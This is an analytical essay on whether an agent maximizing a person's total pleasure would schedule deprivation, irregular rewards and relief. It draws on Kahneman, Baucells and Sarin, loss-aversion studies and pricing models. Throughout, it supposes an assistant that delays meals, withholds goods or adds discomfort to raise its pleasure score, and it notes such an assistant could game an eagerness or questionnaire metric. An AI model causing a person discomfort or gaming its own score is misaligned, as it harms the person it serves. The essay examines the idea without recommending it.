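# Would an agent that maximizes total pleasure schedule deprivation, intermittent rewards and relief?

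## The question and the argument for scheduled lows

How much pleasure people get from something depends partly on what came before it. Food tastes better to a hungry person, and people soon stop noticing a constant comfort. An agent that maximizes a person's total pleasure over time might therefore have a reason to cause lows, by depriving the person of things, rewarding them irregularly, or creating discomfort in order to relieve it. Philosophers, psychologists and economists have worked on parts of this problem, mostly under other names.

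Suppose an assistant orders one person's meals and keeps their calendar, and its score at midnight is the pleasure the person has felt since waking. It can have lunch delivered at noon, when the person would enjoy it moderately, or at two, when the person would be properly hungry and the same sandwich would taste much better. The person would be uncomfortable during the wait. Going by its score alone, should the assistant delay lunch?

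### What the agent adds up

Momentary pleasure is how good or bad an experience feels at one instant. Positive values are pleasure, negative values are displeasure, and zero is neither. In *Mathematical psychics* (1881), the economist Edgeworth imagined a machine, the hedonimeter, that would plot this quantity as it fluctuated with a person's emotions or fell close to zero for hours. The person's happiness between two times would then be the area between the curve and the zero line.

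Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, worked out when this kind of adding up is legitimate. Their term for momentary pleasure is "instant utility", and they impose three rules on the total. Attaching a neutral stretch to an experience changes nothing. Raising the pleasure of any moment never lowers the total. Replacing one stretch with a better one, while the feelings in the rest stay as they were, improves the whole. From these rules (and some technical conditions) they prove that the total must rank experiences by an integral over time,

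total = ∫ v(u(t)) dt,

where u(t) is momentary pleasure at time t and v is a function that never decreases and gives zero at zero. If differences between levels of pleasure are themselves meaningful, v drops out and the total is Edgeworth's plain area. A minute at a given level counts the same at breakfast as at bedtime. Kahneman and his co-authors suggest reading the total as the quantity a benevolent social planner would maximize, which is close to the assistant's position. They do not claim that pleasure is all that matters. Their theory applies once somebody has separately judged that felt pleasure is the right criterion.

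One of their corollaries is that adding a wholly unpleasant stretch to an experience can never raise its total, provided every other moment keeps its value. Delaying lunch is meant to change how lunch feels, so the corollary doesn't settle whether to delay it. Kahneman and colleagues allow for such changes by requiring that each moment's value already include any effect of earlier events. In their example, the better choice between a strenuous walk and a book in the afternoon depends on whether the morning was spent playing tennis or at a computer. The assistant therefore has to compare whole days rather than evaluate the two hungry hours by themselves. Even a day may be too short a unit if a late lunch spoils dinner and a bad temper carries over into tomorrow. The critique *Back to Kahneman* raises the more general worry that stretches of life independent enough to add together may be hard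 to find.

The score must also either subtract displeasure or ignore it. Sidgwick's *Methods of Ethics* treats pain as the negative quantity of pleasure, which must be subtracted when estimating happiness on the whole. This gives the net total, which is pleasure minus displeasure over the whole period. The gross total counts only pleasure. Suppose lunch at noon gives 10 units of pleasure, and waiting until two causes 5 units of displeasure from hunger but adds 3 units of pleasure to the meal through relief. Waiting then raises the gross total from 10 to 13 but lowers the net total from 10 to 8.

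| | Lunch at noon | Lunch at two |
|---|---|---|
| Hunger | 0 | −5 |
| Meal | 10 | 13 |
| Gross total | 10 | 13 |
| Net total | 10 | 8 |

An assistant that maximizes the gross total delays lunch and gains 3. One that maximizes the net total serves lunch at noon, because delaying would lose 2. The question is difficult for the net total but not very hard for the gross total, which ignores displeasure. Under the gross total, hunger that adds 500 to displeasure is as acceptable as hunger that adds 5, and the only loss from a low is the pleasure it displaces.

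People tend to underestimate how much duration matters here. Suppose the hunger is −2.5 an hour for two hours, a total of −5, and the meal lasts half an hour. Relief must lift the meal by 6 an hour to add 3, and by 10 an hour to break even. That is four times the strength of the hunger, because the hunger lasted four times as long. Kahneman and his co-authors make the same point about any mixture of pleasure and pain. For the mixture to be good overall, the ratio of the pleasure's intensity to the pain's must be larger than the ratio of the pain's duration to the pleasure's. They add that people who neglect duration will tend to look back favourably on a short intense pleasure with a long mild pain attached. The feeling that a meal was worth the wait is therefore weak evidence that it was.

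Memory can mislead more directly. In a cold-water experiment that Kahneman and colleagues describe, 32 people held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. They held the other hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the water warmed to 15°C. When asked which trial to repeat, 69 percent chose the longer one, even though it added 30 seconds of cold to the shorter one. An assistant scored by an evening questionnaire could do well by adding a milder discomfort to the end of a bad one, but this would reduce the pleasure felt at the time, which is the score at issue here.

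Total pleasure is also not a measure of how hard people try to get something. Neuroscientists distinguish liking, the pleasure of having a thing, from wanting, the motivation to pursue it, and link the two to partly different brain chemistry. Opiate use shows that people can keep wanting a drug strongly when they enjoy it much less. According to Solomon's *The Opponent-Process Theory of Acquired Motivation* (1980), the first few doses bring a rush and then euphoria, but after many doses the user gets only contentment from the drug and craves it both before and after. Unpredictable rewards could also increase wanting without increasing liking. Animals that have received food only some of the time keep working longer once it stops, but this does not show that they enjoy the food more. If the assistant measured eagerness, it could ration lunch and record an improvement when the person hurried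 to the table, even if the person felt no more pleasure.

### Baseline, adaptation and contrast

A person's baseline is the level against which a new experience feels better or worse. Adaptation is the shift of that level toward the person's recent experience. A contrast effect is a change in how an experience feels because of what the person compares it with.

The zero of the pleasure scale is a fixed neutral feeling, while the baseline is the level of circumstances that produces this feeling, and it shifts as a person adapts. A demonstration with two pails of warm water, one warmer than the other, illustrates the difference. Someone who puts a hand in each will after a while report that both hands feel the same, neither hot nor cold. Each hand has adapted to its own temperature, so the two baselines differ even though the neutral feeling is identical.

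A person who has fully adapted to ordinary life may still feel some pleasure. Sidgwick thought it was a mistake to treat neutral feeling as people's normal condition, with only occasional rises and falls. He wrote that ordinary activities are a frequent source of moderate pleasure for people who are healthy and free from pain and irksome toil. *Beyond the hedonic treadmill* (2006) revises the theory that people always drift back to neutral after good and bad events. It holds that the levels they return to are not neutral and differ from person to person. A low therefore reduces total pleasure by more than it would if people's normal state were neutral. An hour of hunger adds the displeasure of being hungry and also removes the mild contentment that the hour would otherwise have held.

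Hunger can also make a sandwich more pleasant because the body needs food, whatever the person compares the sandwich with. Similarly, salt tastes better when the body is short of sodium, and food becomes less pleasant, sometimes even unpleasant, as the eater fills up during a meal. The assistant can exploit both need and contrast, but need may build up without much suffering, while a contrast with misery presumably requires some misery.

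### Absence, felt absence and inflicted pain

"Deprivation" can mean that a reward is merely absent, that the person feels its absence, or that somebody inflicts a pain. These differ greatly in how unpleasant they are. A person absorbed in work at half past twelve may not mind having no lunch, but by half past one is distracted and irritable. An assistant could create a still stronger contrast by turning off the heating to make the person uncomfortably cold.

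Solomon ran what he called a brief, incomplete experiment in a Philadelphia hospital nursery. He put the nipple of a nursing bottle in the mouths of sleeping babies about 12 hours old, who are usually neither hungry nor thirsty at that age. They woke and sucked. When he took the bottle away after one minute, they began to cry within 5 to 10 seconds and continued for several minutes before falling asleep again. The babies had slept without milk before the bottle came, so their crying illustrates how giving a reward and then withdrawing it can cause distress that the lack of the reward had not. He gives no count of the babies and no measurements beyond the timing, so the episode is more an illustration than a finding.

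Inflicted pain differs from deprivation because ending it doesn't supply something that was missing. Solomon's laboratory also gave dogs 10-second shocks to the hind feet. Their heart rates rose during the shock, then fell below the original level afterwards before recovering. Solomon assumed that heart rate tracks feeling, so he took the drop as a sign of an opposite feeling once the pain stopped. The only benefit of ending the shock was the removal of pain that the experimenters had added.

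An induced low is any period of displeasure or reduced pleasure that the agent causes for the sake of what follows. Gaps between treats, hunger pangs and electric shocks can all qualify, but an argument that justifies the gaps does not automatically justify hunger pangs, let alone shocks. To be justified, each must add enough later pleasure to outweigh the displeasure it causes or the pleasure it removes.

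### Socrates' leg and Cardano's gout

Plato described the pleasure of relief from pain in the *Phaedo*. On the day of his death, Socrates rubs his leg after the jailers have taken off his fetters and remarks on how strangely pleasure is related to pain. He says the two will not come to a person at the same time, yet whoever catches one is generally obliged to take the other as well, as if they were joined in one head. The fetter had caused pain in his leg, and now pleasure seems to have followed. Socrates does not propose seeking pain for the sake of relief, and in the *Republic* Plato doubts that such relief is a true pleasure.

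In *The Book of My Life* (1930), the English version of his autobiography, the sixteenth-century physician and mathematician Girolamo Cardano reports that he often sought out distress because he believed that pleasure "consisted in relief following severe pain". He had largely got rid of his gout, and he tried to bring it back more often than he tried to be free of it. He reasoned that he could easily relieve a pain he had brought on himself. But he avoided insomnia as much as he could, perhaps because he could not end it when he liked.

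Cardano also bit his lips, twisted his fingers and pinched his left arm until the tears came, but for a different reason. He says that without bodily pain he felt a mental anguish worse than anything. He was trading a greater suffering for a smaller one, so a theory of contrast isn't needed to explain what he did.

In a note on the passage about relief, the translator interprets Cardano as holding that pleasure is the absence of pain. On that view, seeking pain for the relief that follows would be pointless, since a man without gout already has everything that recovering from gout could give him. Cardano's reasoning works only if relief is more pleasant than the painless state he started from, and by enough to outweigh the pain of the attack.

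### The argument

Set out step by step, the case for scheduling lows runs as follows.

1. How pleasant an experience is depends on the gap between it and the baseline.
2. The baseline follows recent experience.
3. So a low raises the pleasure of what comes after it.
4. The added pleasure exceeds the cost of the low.
5. No cheaper means gives the same gain.

Therefore an agent that maximizes the net total schedules lows.

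Few people would reject either opening premise outright, but each holds only to a degree. Sidgwick's moderate everyday pleasures suggest that the gap is only part of what makes an experience pleasant. Adaptation also varies. *Hedonic adaptation* (Frederick and Loewenstein, 1999) reviews research on topics including noise, imprisonment, food and cosmetic surgery, and discusses circumstances that promote or impede adaptation. Where the baseline barely moves, a low does little to increase later pleasure.

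Premise 3 also needs a qualification. Tversky and Griffin argue in *Endowment and Contrast Effects in Judgements of Well-being* that a memorable event affects later happiness in two ways. People compare later events with it (the contrast effect), and the memory of it is itself a source of happiness or unhappiness (the endowment effect). A wretched morning can make lunch seem wonderful by comparison, but remembering the morning can also make lunch less pleasant. Good events have both effects too. Griffin and Gonzalez (2013) observe in *Endowment and contrast* that a spectacular meal may leave a person happier or may make the next meal a disappointment. So a low improves what follows only when the comparison outweighs the memory.

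The main dispute is over premises 4 and 5. Someone can accept adaptation and contrast and still see no reason to schedule deprivation, because the first three premises establish only the direction of the effect, not its size. The same contrast that makes a recovery feel good also makes the fall before it feel bad. In the simplest models the two cancel exactly, because the total depends only on where the process starts and ends (path independence). Premise 4 is true only if something makes the pleasure of recovery exceed the pain of the fall, such as a pleasant after-reaction that outlasts the pain, as in Solomon's theory.

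Premise 5 matters because a maximizer takes the best option, not just any option with a net gain. If, unlike in the earlier example, the two-hour delay reduced pleasure by 5 and added 8 to the meal, its net gain would be 3 and premise 4 would be true. But if a half-hour delay reduced pleasure by 1 and added 5, its net gain would be 4, and the assistant would choose it even though the relief would be smaller. Strictly, then, premise 5 should require that no available alternative has a higher net total, whether or not it produces the same amount of relief. The alternatives include a better sandwich at noon, or a delay that ends before the person notices being hungry.

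## When a low pays for itself under an adapting baseline

Whether a low adds more pleasure than it takes away (premise 4) is partly a question of arithmetic. Economists who study adaptation write the first two premises as a pair of equations, which determine how much later pleasure a low can add. Baucells and Sarin (2007), in *Does More Money Buy You More Happiness?*, use a version of these equations to explain why people expect more happiness from extra income than they get.

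In the simplest version, momentary pleasure is v(c − r). Here c is consumption, meaning how much of some good thing the person gets in a period, and r is the baseline. The difference c − r is the gap. The function v turns gaps into pleasure, with v(0) = 0, so someone who gets exactly what they are used to feels neither pleasure nor displeasure. After each period the baseline moves a fraction α of the way across the gap:

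new r = r + α(c − r).

If α is 0, the person never adapts, and if α is 1, the baseline is always whatever they got last time. For income, Baucells and Sarin cite an estimate that each extra dollar raises the income people say they require by 35 to 60 cents. They conclude that about 40 percent of the joy of a raise is gone after a year, which puts α near 0.4 for one-year periods. Their full model also lets the baseline depend on what a person's peers consume, which matters more for salaries than for food.

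In this model, the baseline adapts to what the person has received, regardless of what they were led to expect. The model doesn't include appetites that can be sated and build up again. The worked examples below are new calculations using invented numbers, except where a source is named.

### Why the gaps cancel

Rearranging the second equation gives c − r = (new r − r)/α. Each gap is therefore the baseline's own movement, divided by α. Adding up the gaps over many periods makes all the intermediate baselines drop out:

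sum of gaps = (final r − initial r)/α.

If v is linear with a slope of 1, a gap twice as large feels twice as strong in either direction, and the net total equals this sum. The net total is therefore path independent.

Take a person whose baseline is 10, with α = 0.5, and an assistant that can supply at most 14. If it supplies 14 from the start, the gaps are 4, 2, 1 and so on, and they add up to 8. Suppose it first supplies 6 for one period. That period costs 4 and pulls the baseline down to 8. The first 14 then feels like a gain of 6 instead of 4, the next like 3, then 1.5, and the gains add up to 12. Subtracting the 4 leaves 8 again. The low made everything after it more pleasant, just as premise 3 claims, and gave back exactly what it cost. (The gross total still rises, from 8 to 12.)

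The same thing happens when adaptation is slow. If the baseline adapts at 40 percent a year, a lean month lowers it by only about 4 percent of the shortfall. The person suffers the whole shortfall in that month, and the lower baseline makes up for it over the following years through gains in pleasure that may be too small to notice.

A cycle that returns the baseline to its starting point adds nothing to total pleasure. If consumption alternates between 14 and 6, again with α = 0.5 and a starting baseline of 10, the gaps are +4, −6, +5, −5.5, +5.25 and so on, soon settling at +5.33 and −5.33. The baseline then swings between 8.67 and 11.33, and the gaps in each pair of periods sum to zero.

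Even with path independence, a higher final baseline means a higher total, so an assistant whose score stops at midnight gains by ending the day well above what the person is used to. The disappointment comes the next day, when it no longer counts toward the score. This gives the assistant a reason to schedule a high at the end of the day, but a low beforehand adds nothing to the gain.

### Letting falls count for more, or less

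The loss weight, λ, is how much a fall below the baseline hurts relative to how much an equal rise above it pleases. In the alternation between 14 and 6, each cycle yields 5.33 − 5.33λ, which is +2.67 when λ is 0.5, 0 when λ is 1, and −5.33 when λ is 2.

This holds for any cycle, as long as v is otherwise proportional to the gap. Over a closed cycle, the gaps above the baseline and the gaps below it have the same total size, G, so the net total is (1 − λ)G. With λ above 1, the best G is zero, which means constant consumption. With λ below 1, the agent would maximize G by making the swings as wide as it could, and it would gain most from people who adapt quickly. An alternation that goes d above and d below its average settles at gaps of 2d/(2 − α), so the gaps grow from d to 2d as α goes from 0 to 1.

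Unequal speeds of adaptation affect total pleasure much as the loss weight λ does. Suppose the baseline rises at speed α₊ when things are good and falls at speed α₋ when they are bad. A cycle in which the baseline climbs by R and comes back then gives a net pleasure of R(1/α₊ − λ/α₋). The low increases total pleasure if the person gets used to bad things more than λ times as fast as to good ones. Baucells and Sarin suggest the opposite pattern, since they think people adapt quickly to material goods but may never fully adapt to unemployment, the loss of a spouse or noise.

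### Two sawtooths

So far, a gap of 9 has counted nine times as much as a gap of 1. "Utility engines", a post on the blog EFAVDB, drops that assumption. In its model, pleasure depends on how fast consumption is changing and has two parts. One is proportional to the rate of change and adds up to zero over any cycle. The other is proportional to the square of the rate, positive for rises and negative for falls, so sudden changes count more than proportionally.

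The gain from a cycle follows in a few lines. If consumption falls by Δ at a steady rate over a time T_fall, the squared part contributes −b(Δ/T_fall)² at each instant, where b is its strength. Over the whole fall that comes to −bΔ²/T_fall. A steady fall is also the cheapest, because with squaring, any hurried stretch costs more than an equally slow stretch saves. The way back up contributes +bΔ²/T_rise. Together,

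gain per cycle = bΔ²(1/T_rise − 1/T_fall).

The gain is positive whenever the rise is faster than the fall. The best schedule is a gradual deprivation that the person hardly feels, followed by a sudden restoration. With b = 1, losing 9 units over nine days and regaining them in one day gives a gain of 81 × (1 − 1/9) = 72.

This gain grows without limit as the rise gets shorter, which is a reason to be suspicious of it. EFAVDB presents the formula as an approximation for small changes in consumption, but the optimum involves abrupt jumps, where such an approximation is least reliable. The post also gives no data to support the squared term.

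Most economists assume the opposite curvature. Baucells and Sarin take theirs from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose between risky options, in which each further unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before. They value a gain at its square root and a loss at −2.25 times the square root of its size. With the loss weight rounded to 2 and a baseline that always equals the last period's consumption (α = 1), nine successive rises of 1 give 9 × √1 = 9, and one fall of 9 gives −2 × √9 = −6. The cycle yields +3, so loss aversion (a loss weight above 1) doesn't rule out cycles by itself.

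The order matters a great deal, as the net totals for the two schedules show.

| How a gap of size g feels | Nine rises of 1, one fall of 9 | Nine falls of 1, one rise of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| g, loss weight 1 | 0 | 0 |
| g, loss weight 2 | −9 | −9 |
| g², loss weight 1 | −72 | +72 |
| g², loss weight 2 | −153 | +63 |
| √g, loss weight 1 | +6 | −6 |
| √g, loss weight 2 | +3 | −15 |

EFAVDB remarks that progress in life tends to be gradual and setbacks sudden. This is the worst pattern under its model but the best under diminishing sensitivity, because one large disappointment then hurts less than several small ones that add up to it. The assistant would therefore improve lunch a little every day for nine days and go back to bread and cheese on the tenth, so that all the disappointment falls on one day.

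If the pleasure of a rise is the square root of its size, and the pain of a drop is the square root of its size times a loss weight λ, then a climb in n equal steps followed by a single drop back to the start gives more pleasure than pain whenever n is greater than λ². That takes at least five steps for a loss weight of 2, and at least six for 2.25. With a loss weight of 2 and a total climb limited to 9 units, eighteen steps of half a unit give the highest average net pleasure, 0.35 per period, compared with 0.30 for nine steps of one unit.

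The half-unit steps show a weakness in using a square root, which is infinitely steep at zero and so makes a rise of 0.01 a tenth as pleasant as a rise of 1. If people don't notice small improvements, the nine rises may add little, while the fall still subtracts 6. A gentler curve, ln(1 + g), leaves +1.6 from the same cycle, so the gain doesn't depend entirely on the steepness at zero. It does require that people enjoy each small improvement and that the single large fall hurts much less than in proportion to its size.

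### What the person goes without

In all these examples, a person who always gets 20 is no happier than one who always gets 5, once each is used to it. It is hard to accept that this is true of everything a person might get. The model can include enjoyment of the level itself by adding a term βc, so that pleasure in each period is v(c − r) + βc.

Suppose the assistant can supply at most 20 units a day. Nine rises and a fall then take the person through 11, 12, 13 and so on up to 20, and back to 11. Compared with getting 20 every day, they miss 9 units on the first day, 8 on the second, and 45 over the ten days. The cycle gains 3 from contrast and loses 45β from the missed units, so it produces more total pleasure only if β, the lasting enjoyment of one more unit, is below about 0.067, or a fifteenth of the pleasure of a one-unit rise.

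β may be that small for some things. Baucells and Sarin cite a study of British workers whose job satisfaction was strongly related to changes in their pay but not to its level. A β that small seems much less likely for a warm room or a back that doesn't hurt.

The comparison changes if the assistant has a fixed total of 155 units to supply over the ten days, which is exactly what the climb from 11 to 20 uses. The steady alternative is then 15.5 a day. Both plans deliver the same total consumption, so the βc terms are equal and the cycle keeps its full gain of 3 whatever β is. The cycle saves units on the low days and uses them on the high ones. An agent with enough to supply the best every day has less reason to cause lows than an agent that has to save.

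Baucells and Sarin study a person who has 100 units to consume over ten periods, a baseline that starts low, and peers who consume 5. Consuming a constant 10 yields a total pleasure of 12.0, while the best plan yields 16.1. When peers count for more in the baseline, the best plan's advantage shrinks, with 17.9 against 17.0 for constant consumption. The only low in either best plan is at the start, when the person consumes less than the budget allows, and consumption then rises every period.

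The optimal plan includes drops in consumption when the budget is too small for what the person is used to. It may then stop consumption altogether for some periods to lower the baseline, and build up from there. This follows from diminishing sensitivity to losses. Someone already far below their baseline hardly suffers from falling a little further, so it is better to take the whole loss at once.

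Suppose a person used to spending 10 a day has 30 to last ten days, with α = 1 and Baucells and Sarin's square roots and loss weight, but no comparison with peers. Spending 3 a day gives −5.95 pleasure on the first day and 0 on each later day. Spending nothing on the first day gives −7.12, but increasing spending over the remaining nine days can then add 9.21, for a total of +2.10. In this example, a day of complete deprivation allows 8.05 more total pleasure than spending evenly.

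Part of that gain comes from ending the count on the tenth day, when the climb reaches 16.3. If the assistant starts again with nothing on the eleventh, the drop subtracts 9.09 from the total. Repeated indefinitely, the plan yields only 0.12 per ten days, whereas a climb from 0 to 6 in nine equal steps yields 1.84.

Such a plan can also arise without diminishing sensitivity to losses. *Optimal Consumption under a Habit-Formation Constraint* (Angoshtari, Bayraktar and Young, 2022) works out lifetime consumption for a person who values consumption relative to an adapting habit and refuses to let it fall below a set fraction of that habit. If she is patient and her wealth is low relative to her habit, she consumes only this minimum until the ratio of wealth to habit recovers. An impatient person always consumes more than the minimum. Savings earn interest in this model, so the lean period is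 worthwhile partly because waiting makes her richer.

The agent gains little by withholding goods to which it adapts little or not at all, because doing so barely lowers the baseline. Baucells and Sarin call these "basic goods" and count food, sleep and friendship among them, though they add that for the rich, food becomes a matter of status and people do adapt to it. In one of their examples, a person divides 100 units between a basic good and one to which they adapt at once. The adaptive good has twice the weight in total pleasure, yet the best plan allocates 68 units to the basic one.

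### Shops that raise prices in order to cut them

Research on pricing has produced theorems about a closely related problem. Shoppers remember past prices and form a reference price from them. A price below it feels like a gain and a price above it like a loss. *Efficient Algorithms for Dynamic Pricing Problem with Reference Price Effect* (Chen, Hu and Hu, 2015) presents a model in which demand falls as the price rises, but also increases when the price is below the reference price and decreases when it is above, depending on the size of the gap. The reference price moves part of the way toward each new price, just as the baseline does. A sale therefore brings in more buyers today but lowers the reference price, which makes tomorrow's ordinary price look worse.

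A shop that alternates high and low prices is using the assistant's trick, and whether this is profitable depends on the same asymmetry between gains and losses. Kopalle, Rao and Assunção (1996), in *Asymmetric Reference Price Effects and Dynamic Pricing Policies*, extended an earlier numerical finding by deriving it analytically for a monopolist. The best prices cycle if all customers weigh gains more than losses, and the best price is constant if they all weigh losses more. Popescu and Wu (2007), in *Dynamic Pricing Strategies with Reference Effects*, proved a similar result for a very general class of demand models. The optimal price converges to a steady level if consumers are loss-averse, and cycles otherwise.

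*Dynamic Pricing with Gain-Seeking Reference Price Effects* (Hu, Chen and Hu, 2016) studies markets where buyers respond more to gains than to losses. It finds that even a firm that considers only the current period can produce very complicated price movements. In one special case, it proves that the best policy is "cyclic skimming", in which the price starts high, steps down and then jumps back up, so buyers get a run of discounts and then one large surcharge. This resembles the schedule of slow improvement and sudden reset, although in these models it comes from the greater weight of gains and not from diminishing sensitivity.

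The rule is less simple when customers differ. Kopalle and his co-authors found that price cycles can be optimal even when only a small share of customers weigh gains more than losses. *Does Loss Aversion Preclude Price Variation?* (Chen and Nasiry, 2020) shows that a firm may do best with cycles even when every customer is loss averse, provided customers differ in how sensitive they are and the firm must charge them all the same price. A canteen that sets one menu for everybody might be able to exploit such differences, but an assistant that serves one person can't.

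The parallel is limited because a shop maximizes profit, not its customers' pleasure. Demand can't fall below zero, so the most a shop can lose from an annoyed customer on a given day is that day's purchase. Further annoyance doesn't reduce that day's profit, but an agent that maximizes net pleasure has to subtract all of it. The pricing results confirm that the asymmetry between gains and losses determines whether cycles are worthwhile in models of this kind, but they don't establish whether feelings respond more to gains or to losses. Even for purchases, the evidence is divided. Chen, Hu and Hu cite several studies in which shoppers responded more to losses and several in which they responded more to gains.

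### Do losses weigh more when people feel them?

The usual estimate that losses weigh about twice as much as equal gains comes from people's choices. Most people refuse a coin-flip bet unless they could win roughly twice what they might lose. But they may refuse because they expect a loss to hurt more than it does, and an agent that adds up felt pleasure needs a weight based on how losses and gains actually feel.

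Kermer, Driver-Linn and colleagues argue in *Loss Aversion Is an Affective Forecasting Error* (2006) that the asymmetry between losses and gains lies mostly in how people expect to feel. Their first study had 54 participants and used a card-guessing game of 44 rounds. Some participants played with $5 from the experimenters, were randomly assigned to finish $4 up or $4 down, and then rated their happiness every 30 seconds for two minutes. Others watched a computer play and predicted how they would have felt. The predictors expected the loss to affect them more than the gain, but among the players, the winners were no happier than the losers.

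In the second study, 51 students received $5, predicted their feelings, and then won another $5 or lost $3 on a coin toss. They expected the $3 loss to affect them more than the $5 gain, both immediately and ten minutes later. The losers felt better than predicted at both times, and the winners felt about as good as predicted. Kermer and colleagues also asked 27 of the students what they would be thinking about. The losers had mostly predicted disappointment, but afterwards mostly reported thinking that they were still $2 ahead.

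This is good evidence that people overestimate how much small losses will hurt. It is weaker evidence that the felt loss weight is 1. In the first study only about 25 people played, and if winning and losing $4 left them equally happy, the game affected them too little to compare the two effects. In the second, the gain was $5 and the loss was $3, so if feeling were proportional to money, equal impact would have meant a loss weight of about 1.7. The students had also just received $5, so even the losers left with more money than they had brought. Kermer and colleagues accept that losses may sometimes affect people more than gains, and maintain only that people would still overestimate the difference.

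A later review by Sokol-Hessner and Rutledge (2018) reports that people's happiness after gains and losses is not related to the loss aversion they show when making decisions. So an assistant can't infer from a person's choices how strongly they will feel a loss compared with a gain, since someone who turns down every risky bet may take a loss calmly.

The results differ for larger and more lasting losses. *Money, Well-Being, and Loss Aversion* (Boyce et al., 2013) reports that falls in income affected well-being more than equal rises did, based on surveys that followed 28,723 people in Germany and 20,570 in the United Kingdom over years. Boyce and colleagues present this as a challenge to the view that loss aversion is only a forecasting error. They suggest that small, stable increases in income might serve well-being best, even if long-term growth were somewhat lower.

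De Neve, Ward and colleagues (2017), in *The Asymmetric Experience of Positive and Negative Economic Growth*, asked the same question about whole economies. They combined three sets of surveys:

- the Gallup World Poll, with over a million respondents in more than 150 countries between 2005 and 2013
- the Eurobarometer, with about as many in 15 European countries since the early 1970s
- an American health survey, with nearly 2.3 million between 2005 and 2010

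For each survey, De Neve and colleagues estimated separate slopes between growth and well-being for years or quarters in which the economy grew and those in which it shrank. They controlled for respondents' age, sex, education and marital status, and for fixed differences between countries or states. Well-being was more than twice as sensitive to contraction as to growth. Most of their measures ask people to judge their lives overall, which is quite different from measuring momentary pleasure. But the Gallup poll also asked whether people had felt enjoyment, worry or stress, among other feelings, for much of the previous day, and they report the same asymmetry for feelings as for life satisfaction.

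Neither study isolates the effect of a fall in consumption. People whose income drops have often also lost a job or become ill, and a recession frightens many who keep their jobs and their pay. Some of the extra weight on losses may come from these other misfortunes. An assistant that served plainer lunches for a week would cause none of them, so a loss weight of 2 probably overstates the harm of a mild and safe low. A weight of 2 is a better guess for lows serious enough to threaten a person's security.

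If felt pleasure were proportional to the gap, any loss weight above 1 would rule out cycles. The remaining case for cycles depends on diminishing sensitivity, which these data barely test. De Neve and colleagues fit a straight line on each side of zero, so we can't tell from their estimates whether one deep recession hurts less than two shallow ones. The estimates do suggest that short recessions can undo the gains in well-being from longer expansions. That counts somewhat against slow improvement with sudden resets, since an economy that grows for years and then contracts roughly follows that schedule.

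The loss weight may also differ between people and situations. Mellers and Yin (2023) argue in *Reference-Point Theory* that how strongly people react to gains and losses depends on how they feel about the reference point, and that some people are gain seeking, meaning that gains affect them more than losses do. For such people, even the plain alternation between 14 and 6 could increase total pleasure.

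## When rationing a reward raises the total

Pleasure can fade because of satiation as well as a moving baseline. Someone who eats four squares of chocolate in a row usually enjoys the fourth less than the first, although four squares have hardly changed what they are used to. They have had enough for now, and tomorrow the chocolate will taste good again. Satiation gives the assistant a different reason to hold rewards back, and this kind of delay may cause less discomfort, because a person who has had enough may not mind waiting.

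### A stock that fills and empties

Baucells and Sarin (2007), in *Predicting Utility under Satiation and Habituation*, treat satiation as a stock, y, that each use fills and time empties. If a person consumes an amount c in some period, then

pleasure = v(y + c) − v(y)

new y = γ(y + c),

where γ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the stock that is left one period later. The curve v flattens as it rises, so a unit on top of a full stock adds little. Suppose v is the square root and γ is 0.5. The first unit gives a pleasure of 1. If the person then has one unit every day, the stock settles at 1 before each use, and each unit gives √2 − √1, or 0.41.

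With only a moving baseline, the same amount every day eventually gives no pleasure, whereas in the satiation model it continues to give 0.41. On a day without the reward, a person with a baseline of 1 feels a fall of 1, but in the satiation model the day gives v(y) − v(y) = 0.

Most rewards produce both effects, at different speeds. Over a week, a person wants a change of dish, and over several years they get used to better restaurants. Baucells and Sarin combine the two in one model, where the baseline r still moves a fraction α of the way toward each period's consumption:

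pleasure = v(y + c − r) − v(y)

new y = γ(y + c − r).

Only consumption above the baseline now adds to the stock, so someone used to classical music can listen all day without tiring of it. Consumption below the baseline reduces the stock and can push it below zero, which represents craving in the model.

The combined model also implies that a missed reward hurts less when the stock is larger. With a baseline of 1, square-root utility and a loss weight of 2.25, going without lowers pleasure by 2.25 if the stock is empty, by 1 if it is 1, and by only 0.27 if it is 4. Baucells and Sarin give the example of someone who doesn't mind missing tennis today after playing all week. If the assistant is going to withhold something, it should do so just after the person has had plenty of it.

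### From less to more

Suppose a person has a fixed budget to spread over a known number of periods. With satiation alone, the best plan is nearly flat, with larger portions in the first period, when the stock is empty, and in the last, when there is no later enjoyment to reduce. With an adapting baseline alone, the best plan rises if the baseline starts low enough. For the combined model, Baucells and Sarin prove that if v is a curve like the square root, a person who starts with no habit and no satiation does best with consumption that rises from the second period onward. It rises from the first period too if α is at least as large as γ.

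CFA Institute's *Determinants of Experienced Utility* (2013), a digest of a later article by the same pair, recommends consuming in a "crescendo", from less to more, and taking up only a few habit-forming goods.

The baseline in this plan begins at zero, so even a small first portion feels like a gain, and starting small doesn't induce a low. The same portion would feel like a loss to a person already used to more. The plan also depends on knowing when the end will come, because it saves the largest portions for last. Baucells and Sarin expect the best path to rise less steeply when the timing of the end is uncertain.

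People with projection bias, the tendency to expect their future tastes to resemble their present ones more than they will, tend to miss this path. Someone who expects their baseline to stay the same will think a steady budget is best, so they start too high and leave too little room for later increases.

Satiation leads to a similar mistake. In one of Baucells and Sarin's examples, a shopper divides 100 units between a food that satiates and a good that doesn't, to last ten periods. The best split is about 25 units of the food and 75 of the other good, which yields a total of 18.2. A shopper who arrives unsatiated and expects to stay that way buys 50 of each, predicts a total of 22.4 and gets 17.0.

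Part of the trouble may be that people don't think about adaptation. *Anticipating Adaptation to Products* (2008) reports that consumers often fail to predict that they will enjoy a product less over time, even though their beliefs about adaptation are correct. Drawing their attention to how long they would own the product made them apply those beliefs.

Drawing attention to the whole sequence has a similar effect. Loewenstein and Prelec (1993), in *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, asked 95 Harvard undergraduates to choose between a free dinner at a fancy French restaurant and one at a local Greek restaurant. Of the 82 who preferred the French dinner, 80 percent wanted it in one month rather than two. But when the choice covered both dinners, one in each month, 57 percent put the Greek dinner first.

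This preference isn't evidence that the rising order feels better. Loewenstein and Prelec list several possible reasons for it. People may expect the second dinner to seem better by contrast, enjoy looking forward to it, or give too much weight to how a sequence ends.

### A better peak and a worse total

Craving makes the next reward more intense. In the combined model, someone with a stock of −1 and a baseline of 0 gets 2.25 from a unit that would otherwise give 1. With 100 units to consume, α = 0.3 and γ = 0.5, Baucells and Sarin find that the most intense single moment comes from consuming 26 units, going without for four periods, and consuming the other 74 in the last period. The peak is then 12, compared with 10 if the person saves all 100 units for the last period.

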